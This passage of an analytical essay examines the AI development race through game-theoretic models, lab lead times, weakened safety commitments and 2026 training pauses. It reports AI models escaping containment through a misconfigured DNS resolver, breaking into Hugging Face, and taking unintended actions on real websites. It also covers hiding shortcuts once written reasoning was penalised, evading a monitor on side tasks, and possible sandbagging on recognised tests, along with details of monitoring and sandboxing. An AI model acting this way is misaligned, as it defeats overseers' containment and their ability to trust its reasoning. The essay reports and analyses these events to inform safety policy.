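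*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar calculation in which nobody gains anything unless somebody builds the AI. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. A commenter objects that leaders might value winning far more than the post assumes, because powerful AI could save them from ageing and death.

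### Trading safety for speed

Real companies can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

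They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

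s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity make everyone less careful. A wider range of skill makes everyone more careful, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins.

The table applies their formulas to µ = 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
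|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowing more about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, since a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This weakens the case for companies sharing their progress, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

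Under the same assumptions, two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of skill each choose a safety level of 0.75. If one team switches to full safety and its rival doesn't react, the careful team still wins about 35% of the time, because it is sometimes much more skilled, and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to 16%. If the rival knows about the switch, it raises its own safety to about 0.90, because it can now win while taking less risk. The chance of disaster then falls to about 5%, and both teams do better than before.

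This is more encouraging for a developer that wants to be careful than for one that wants to give up agents. The careful team is still competing for the same prize, but more slowly. A company without agents might have no chance of winning, which is more like leaving the race. Even leaving reduces the risk in this model. If one of five teams leaves, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 63%. But the model treats every team as equally careful. If the most careful team left, the others might be more dangerous, which is Anthropic's reason for staying.

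### Races that nobody wants to be in

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and the danger rises.

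The model also has a critical market size, below which each firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

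The researchers also find that if one company convincingly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave everyone better off. This agrees with the two-team calculation above. In both cases, though, rivals have to believe the commitment, and a company can easily claim to be careful while racing in private.

Their model offers an alternative to Sacks's explanation of why executives ask for regulation. A company that expects to lose by racing, but to lose more by stopping alone, has a selfish reason to want rules that slow everyone down. It needn't be trying to keep out smaller competitors, although the rules might also do that.

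### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two rivals, which could be companies or countries, deciding when to deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs 9 and the AI has a 90% chance of being safe. A safe AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, while an unsafe one costs both sides 1,000. The two outcomes for a player are then:

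- deploying first: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 9 = −19
- letting the rival deploy first: −0.1 × 1,000 = −100

The expected cost of catastrophe, 100, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the player compares them. Deploying first is better by 81, and would be better by the same amount if the catastrophe cost a million. With these numbers, a player will deploy whenever a safe AI is worth more than 10, even though it can expect to gain only if a safe AI is worth more than about 121. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the top of that range to about 232 but doesn't change whether players deploy.

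The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the case where neither side deploys, which would give both 0. Tan justifies this by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. The argument also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys, which in the two-firm example would mean that a second racer adds no danger. Tan contrasts this analysis with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from moving first.

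A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals is under more pressure to deploy first. If a player thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, deploying first appears to save it another 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, more than the 81 it gained before. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Musk. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest, but if each acts on that belief, their fear of a catastrophe will lead them to hurry.

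Tan proposes reducing the prize for coming first. In this example, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of the value of a safe AI would remove the suicide region.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race, because the reward for winning would remain. Events in 2026 count partly against this. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused model training, and the heads of its main rivals called for or endorsed a slower pace. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and no leading company has left the race.

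### The philosophical case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in anyone's interest, even the likely winner's. They write mainly about countries. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change two of its payoffs.

| What the players do | Supporters' view: value to A | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
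|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One reason to place a lower value on mutual racing is that it raises several separate risks, including a preventive war by the losing side, and solving alignment would deal with only one of them. Racing while the other side holds back may also be worth less because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Dominance might take a very large lead, and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing a model or by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers.

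In the last column, if B holds back, A gets 3 whether it races or not. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is now better only if B races, so any doubt that B will hold back gives A a reason to race. The case for holding back therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further argument that A can influence B. If A races, B may conclude that it has to race too, while restraint leaves room for cooperation or deterrence. They take no position on what A should do if B is certain to race.

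In 2025, they thought no race between countries had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. Companies, however, appear to be racing already, judging by employees who wrote in July 2026 of intense competitive pressure. A developer today therefore has to persuade rivals to stop racing, which is harder than not provoking a race in the first place.

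### How people play the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether players respond to each other in this way. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but the more often winners had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose everything in a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

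The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponents. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title, that being behind makes Unsafe play more likely, is less certain. It was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

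Copying is encouraging for a careful developer, because people can copy caution too. But the experiment can't test Tan's argument, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks rather than everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the results don't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some of it may just have been a response to the scoring, which gave two Unsafe players 2 points each per round and two Safe players only 1 each.

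A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had language models play similar games. The models differed in how they responded to risk and to their opponents, and rewording a game could change how a model played, so they are poor stand-ins for executives.

### When a rival steps in within hours

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

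This is the clearest case of a rival taking a cautious developer's place, and it shows that a refusal can achieve little when a competitor has a similar product ready. However, OpenAI may not have fully taken Anthropic's place. It said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, though critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic also gained from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

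Anthropic had restricted how a customer could use an existing model. If it had instead declined to train a new capability that no other company had, the Pentagon would have had to wait for somebody else to build it. The length of that wait would have depended on how far behind the other developers were.

### How far behind the rivals are

The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

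Estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones depend on the tests used. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer estimate is probably a better guide to how soon a rival could do the same work for customers.

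The gap also differs between capabilities. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it outranked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. It was still the best open-weight model at these tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

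Hacking is also the skill for which American companies have shown the most restraint, as when Anthropic delayed Mythos. Chinese developers had not caught up by July, but by early August the Astra model from OpenAI, an American rival, had made enough progress in cybersecurity that OpenAI paused parts of the model's development.

We can use these gaps to estimate roughly how much restraint would delay a capability. Suppose the leading American company could build a particular capability by January, the second by April and the best Chinese developer by August.

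| Who declines to build it | When it first exists | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second American company | January | None |
| Only the leading company | April | 3 months |
| Every American company | August | 7 months |

Only the leading company can therefore delay a capability by acting alone, and only for as long as its lead lasts. If any other company holds back, the benefit has to come from influencing rivals or from not having a dangerous model of its own that could escape or be obtained by people who would misuse it.

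The delay could be longer than the table suggests, because developers that are behind learn from those ahead. A Chinese developer can't distil a capability from an American model that doesn't have it, and it might not know that a training method works until somebody else has shown it. But the delay could be shorter if the researchers and chips that a company no longer needs after holding back go to its rivals.

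The gap with China may also be changing. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing it. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. In the example above, a nine-month gap would give American companies that held back together two more months.

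## What developers have promised and what they have done

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised in writing to stop under certain conditions, and both have since dropped or weakened those promises. In the second half of 2026, each company paused or postponed training of its most capable models, which neither had publicly done while its promise was in force.

### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage before AGI might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI expected to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

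OpenAI's offer was unusually generous, but OpenAI would have been the judge of whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI. A company that thinks it is the most careful developer will seldom find a rival that qualifies. The Charter also defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so OpenAI was promising to help someone else build a very capable agent, not to leave it unbuilt.

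Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the offer out of the principles it published in April 2026. The new text, OpenAI's *Our principles*, still allows for solving some problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI also reserves the right to change its positions and promises to be open about when and why it does. The old clause included a probability and a date, so outsiders had much more basis for arguing about whether it applied than they do with the new wording.

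### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central passage, in which Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

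Even this promise only required Anthropic to build stronger safeguards if a model became dangerous enough. Once it had them, Anthropic could carry on without having to leave out a capability.

One of Anthropic's original thresholds was directly about agency. A model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require the stricter safeguards. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

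Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment to pause whether or not rivals did. In the introduction, Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on several developers, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It argued that the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

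Anthropic gave up the promise before competition forced it to choose between the promise and its position in the field. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it fits a general problem with such promises, which developers can make easily when the threshold is years away but find hard to keep when a model is about to reach it.

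### The promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defined in February as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It may seldom apply, since the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. But only a clear leader can postpone a capability by acting alone, so the promise at least covers the case where a lone delay would do the most good.

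The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match their safety or delay until it can. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors falls short. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all four qualified would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

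Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards if it can adopt them at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Other developers leave themselves similar room. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind described the safeguards in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

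These clauses make sense for a company in an assurance game, where holding back benefits each company only if the others do it too. But if every company waits for evidence about the others, none has promised to hold back first.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments it finds reasonable. Mowshowitz still prefers this to keeping the commitments on paper and quietly breaking them later. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race by stalling regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

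### Who could make Anthropic stop

Under the new policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to proceed. The board and the company's trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose much of the danger.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether anyone would still have the authority to delay a model after a missed revenue target. Outside shareholders can enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Sharma suggests that, before each launch, finance chiefs calculate what a 90-day delay would cost, so that a company doesn't discover during a crisis that it can't afford one. That calculation seems a better test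 of a promise than its wording, especially for a company with computing bills like Anthropic's.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it, but every developer is free to do that. Amodei went a little further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise applies regardless of what rivals do, but outsiders can't check what Anthropic's leaders believe.

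EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI research by that date. The plan grew out of a concern that policies aimed only at stopping dangerous deployments might not be enough.

### Models that companies finished and held back

The earliest well-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text, so it first released a much smaller version, then larger ones, and finally the full model nine months later, in November. The delay cost little, since OpenAI had no product to sell. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman now thinks the worries were overblown but led to OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment, in which it releases models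 step by step and learns from how people use them.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting about a year, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot. The episode shows how a rival can end a company's restraint, because once the public had ChatGPT, withholding Claude no longer kept that kind of system off the market.

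Anthropic made a similar choice in 2026 with its much more capable Mythos-class models. It had built one by February but did not put the class on general release until June. *The Price of Safety Claims*, a post on a personal blog, reports that before clearing Mythos Preview even for internal use, Anthropic ran about a dozen sets of assessments, including 61 tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, and monitored the model for a week on real coding tasks. Early versions were significantly better than previous models at completing a side task without alerting a monitor.

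Anthropic then used Mythos Preview in its own research while most customers waited. By March, its research staff reported that the model had greatly increased their output. The delay therefore didn't slow Anthropic's work on the next model, and it may have given the company a private advantage. The delay also had no obvious commercial cost. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although it might have grown faster with an earlier release.

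The blog post also describes a more lasting restriction. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products: Fable 5, which has full safeguards and is open to the public, and Mythos 5, which only trusted clients can use. This limits who can use the hacking skill as long as Anthropic keeps the products separate, but the skill is still in the weights.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to a judgement about agency. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said on September 28 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

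Much of what customers want from an agent is persistence. A coding agent is of little use if it gives up at the first failed test, but if it never gives up, it may look for a way around an access restriction. OpenAI evidently decided that the balance in GPT-6.1 was wrong. It kept trying to build persistent agents and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's August pause affected training as well as release. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

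- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and writes working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Both conditions describe an agent, since a model that needed a person to direct each step would meet neither. *The Price of Safety Claims* explains that OpenAI's framework requires the strictest safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it, and that development must stop until those safeguards are in place. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights and halted internal work with it that did not meet the new standards.

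On August 18, OpenAI cited the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for concern in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on a model it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about alignment. It had also temporarily stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach outside networks, so that staff could review each one.

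The new monitoring may be a greater burden than the two-week pause because it uses computing for as long as OpenAI keeps it running. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI expected this to require computing equal to about 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. It hasn't disclosed how much of its inference, the computing used to run all its models, it monitors. If it monitored half, the system would add about 10% to the total.

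This was real training restraint, and the blog post found no publicly disclosed training pause in the previous three years. But Altman said the slowdown would not affect products due soon, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company had paused to improve its safeguards and study the model's alignment, not to reduce the model's hacking ability. Astra's better behaviour in later tests suggests that such work can help, although nobody has separated the effect of the pause from OpenAI's other changes to training.

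The second pause followed an accident on September 20, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a misconfigured DNS resolver, the part of a network that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected the incident, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and strengthened its defences.

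This pause lasted 11 days, slightly less than the August pause, but it was broader. It also came after OpenAI had rebuilt much of its research infrastructure in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The repeated failure is a reason to doubt that a week or two is enough time for a company to secure its systems. But OpenAI detected the second escape and stopped work, which is how a safety procedure should work when containment fails.

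### Anthropic's delayed training run

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. On November 30, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks described earlier. The two statements may well refer to the same delay, so they shouldn't count as two acts of restraint.

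Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses followed specific incidents. Improving security before pretraining makes sense, because there is no model to steal yet.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A hundred people would be only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had earlier in the year. But researchers who build frontier models are scarce, so moving them could slow capability work well after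 the training run begins.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that shareholders don't always punish restraint. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and some buyers may have been responding more to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption.

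### Training without the internet

Both companies have also changed the conditions under which they train or test models. OpenAI decided to train frontier models without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes sandboxing as one part of a system of safeguards that runs from research to release.

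OpenAI does not rely on any single barrier to contain its models, according to 凤凰网. The company limits which files and tools a model can use, separates jobs on virtual machines and cuts its training clusters off from the outside network. It tests these barriers by having its strongest models try to break out or contact other isolated agents. A central system called Control Room can block a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. For frontier research, output is also blocked if Control Room fails.

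In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

These limits make training harder for a company that sells agents. An agent that will book travel or research a market must learn to deal with websites that change, break or ask for a login. Without the live internet, developers have to build imitations or use saved copies, which takes work and may leave gaps in the agent's skills. But both companies can still train models on long tasks, so they have given up a convenient and realistic way to train this ability without giving up the ability itself.

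Better containment during training could also make it easier for a model to behave differently in real use, unless the imitation of the internet is convincing. If a model never reaches the real internet during training but often does when customers use it, a working connection is a clue that training is over. Neither company has reported this, but the possibility means that limiting a model's access can make it harder to limit its situational awareness.

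### What developers choose not to reward or punish

Developers training a model have to decide whether to penalise what it writes in its reasoning. Suppose a model told to repair a program writes that it will alter the test instead. If the developer penalises that statement, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its reasoning and still altering the test.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest.

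Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy is a form of training restraint, because such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. The model may look less well behaved as a result, but overseers keep a useful source of evidence, and the company gives up little that customers pay for.

A developer can also break such a rule without noticing. *The Price of Safety Claims* cites cases, documented in Anthropic's August risk report, in which a model's reasoning leaked into the systems that scored it. Developers with such a policy therefore need to check the training process regularly, which is one reason to give outside evaluators access to more than the finished model.

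Developers could adopt a similar policy for self-knowledge by dropping any training that makes a model better at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much more often as its training went on, which is one reason a developer might want such a policy. If a small set of artificial scenarios causes most of an increase like this, removing them might barely affect ordinary performance. But some of those scenarios may also teach the model to behave well. The developer would then have to choose between better results on safety tests and results it has more reason to believe.

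Before clearing Mythos Preview for internal use, Anthropic ran tests in which it suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, but suppressing that awareness during a test does not change what the model learns.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions to challenge its claim to be unusually responsible. Amodei replied with his own list, and Mowshowitz covered the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

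Four of Calvin's items were about building AI faster. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power and spent heavily on accelerating AI research, and Claude was leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about promises: the removal of the unilateral commitment to pause, and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models.

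The other three concerned Anthropic's public conduct. It had told Congress that Claude's hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals, and had later walked this back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had shared a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. He defended the changes to the company's frameworks as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then listed decisions from the past year that he considered good for safety and costly to the company. They included:

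- supporting SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed;
- putting strict safeguards on biological questions;
- delaying Mythos;
- standing up to the Pentagon;
- supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei thought these far outweighed Calvin's items. They probably show that Anthropic will give up money for what it considers good reasons. But only the Mythos delay held back a whole model, and Anthropic had already trained that one. The biological safeguards restrict what a customer can get from a model. The company could do everything else on the list while training more capable agents as fast as possible.

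Calvin's first four items suggest that Anthropic was doing roughly that. Calling them ordinary business is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, since Anthropic has never hidden its plan to stay at the frontier. But it also means conceding that Anthropic's ordinary business includes using AI to speed up AI research, the capability Amodei most wants to limit. The delayed training run and the reassignment of model-building staff are better evidence of restraint than most of what he listed in October.

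### Delays, but no lasting refusal

The table leaves out promises and includes only what developers have done. The costs are rough descriptions, because the companies have published few figures.

| What the developer did | How long it lasted | Main cost | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages | 9 months | Little; it had no product to sell | Release |
| Anthropic kept the first Claude for research | About a year | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Release |
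| Anthropic delayed general release of Mythos-class models | About 4 months | Possible sales | Release |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning in August | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | Research time | Training |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | 11 days | Research time | Training |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer version came out within about two months | Possible sales | Release |
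| Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | Research time and part of its lead | Training |
| OpenAI ended live internet access in frontier training | Continuing | Less realistic practice for agents | Training conditions |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations | Continuing when announced | Less realistic tests | Test conditions |
| Google declined to penalise written reasoning | Continuing | An easy way to make reasoning look better | Training method |

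None of these measures is a lasting refusal to train agentic capability or situational awareness. The pauses postponed capabilities but did not rule any of them out, and the continuing practices change how a model learns or how its developer tests it. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before using new models for research also only delays their use. Microsoft opposes AI that seems conscious, but this position concerns how AI appears, and the company still sells agents.

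Some restraint may not appear in public records. A company has good reason to announce a six-week delay, but it may drop a troublesome set of training tasks without telling anyone, or mention it only in a technical document. Such small decisions could matter a good deal for situational awareness, which few customers would miss. A leading company's refusal to build agents is much less likely to stay hidden, because customers would notice if its models stopped getting better at long tasks.

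## Could coordination or regulation make restraint hold?

A company that holds back alone loses sales and gains at most a few months of safety, so most people who want restraint want rivals to hold back together. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed its letter. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

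An arrangement that gave them that confidence would need to define the training it restricts, check whether companies comply, and punish those that don't. It would also need to include everyone who could take a restrained company's place. Defining the restricted training and checking compliance are especially difficult for agentic capability and situational awareness.

### Drawing the line

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, and some laws already use it to decide which models to cover. California's SB 53 applies once a developer uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. But a threshold like this doesn't distinguish between a model trained to predict text and one trained on day-long hacking tasks if both use the same number of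 operations.

A limit could also apply to general ability. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei has credited OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A limit on perplexity would slow general progress, but reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

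Regulators could instead restrict training tasks, for example by forbidding training on jobs that take a skilled person more than a day. But a developer could split a week-long job into seven one-day tasks that build on one another, and the model might still learn to follow a plan across all seven. A ban on hacking tasks would be clearer, though finding and fixing security holes is part of ordinary programming.

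A cap on what the finished model can do would be harder to evade by relabelling tasks. Evaluators already measure the length of tasks an agent can reliably complete. But they can do this only after training, and a model that recognises the test could do badly on purpose.

Capping measured situational awareness might make things worse. If a rule allowed models to mention being tested in at most 10% of tests, a developer could comply by penalising every mention, and the model would probably learn to stop mentioning tests it still recognised. In the Google training run described earlier, a penalty mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning similarly led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. A safer rule would keep descriptions of current safety tests out of the training text and scenarios that resemble them out of the practice tasks, though it wouldn't cover what a model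 works out for itself.

### What inspectors could see

A rule about training material needs inspectors who can see that material. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are the only inspectors now available who could. They could read the practice tasks, the graders' instructions and the filters on the training text. They could also check whether a developer had penalised a model's written reasoning.

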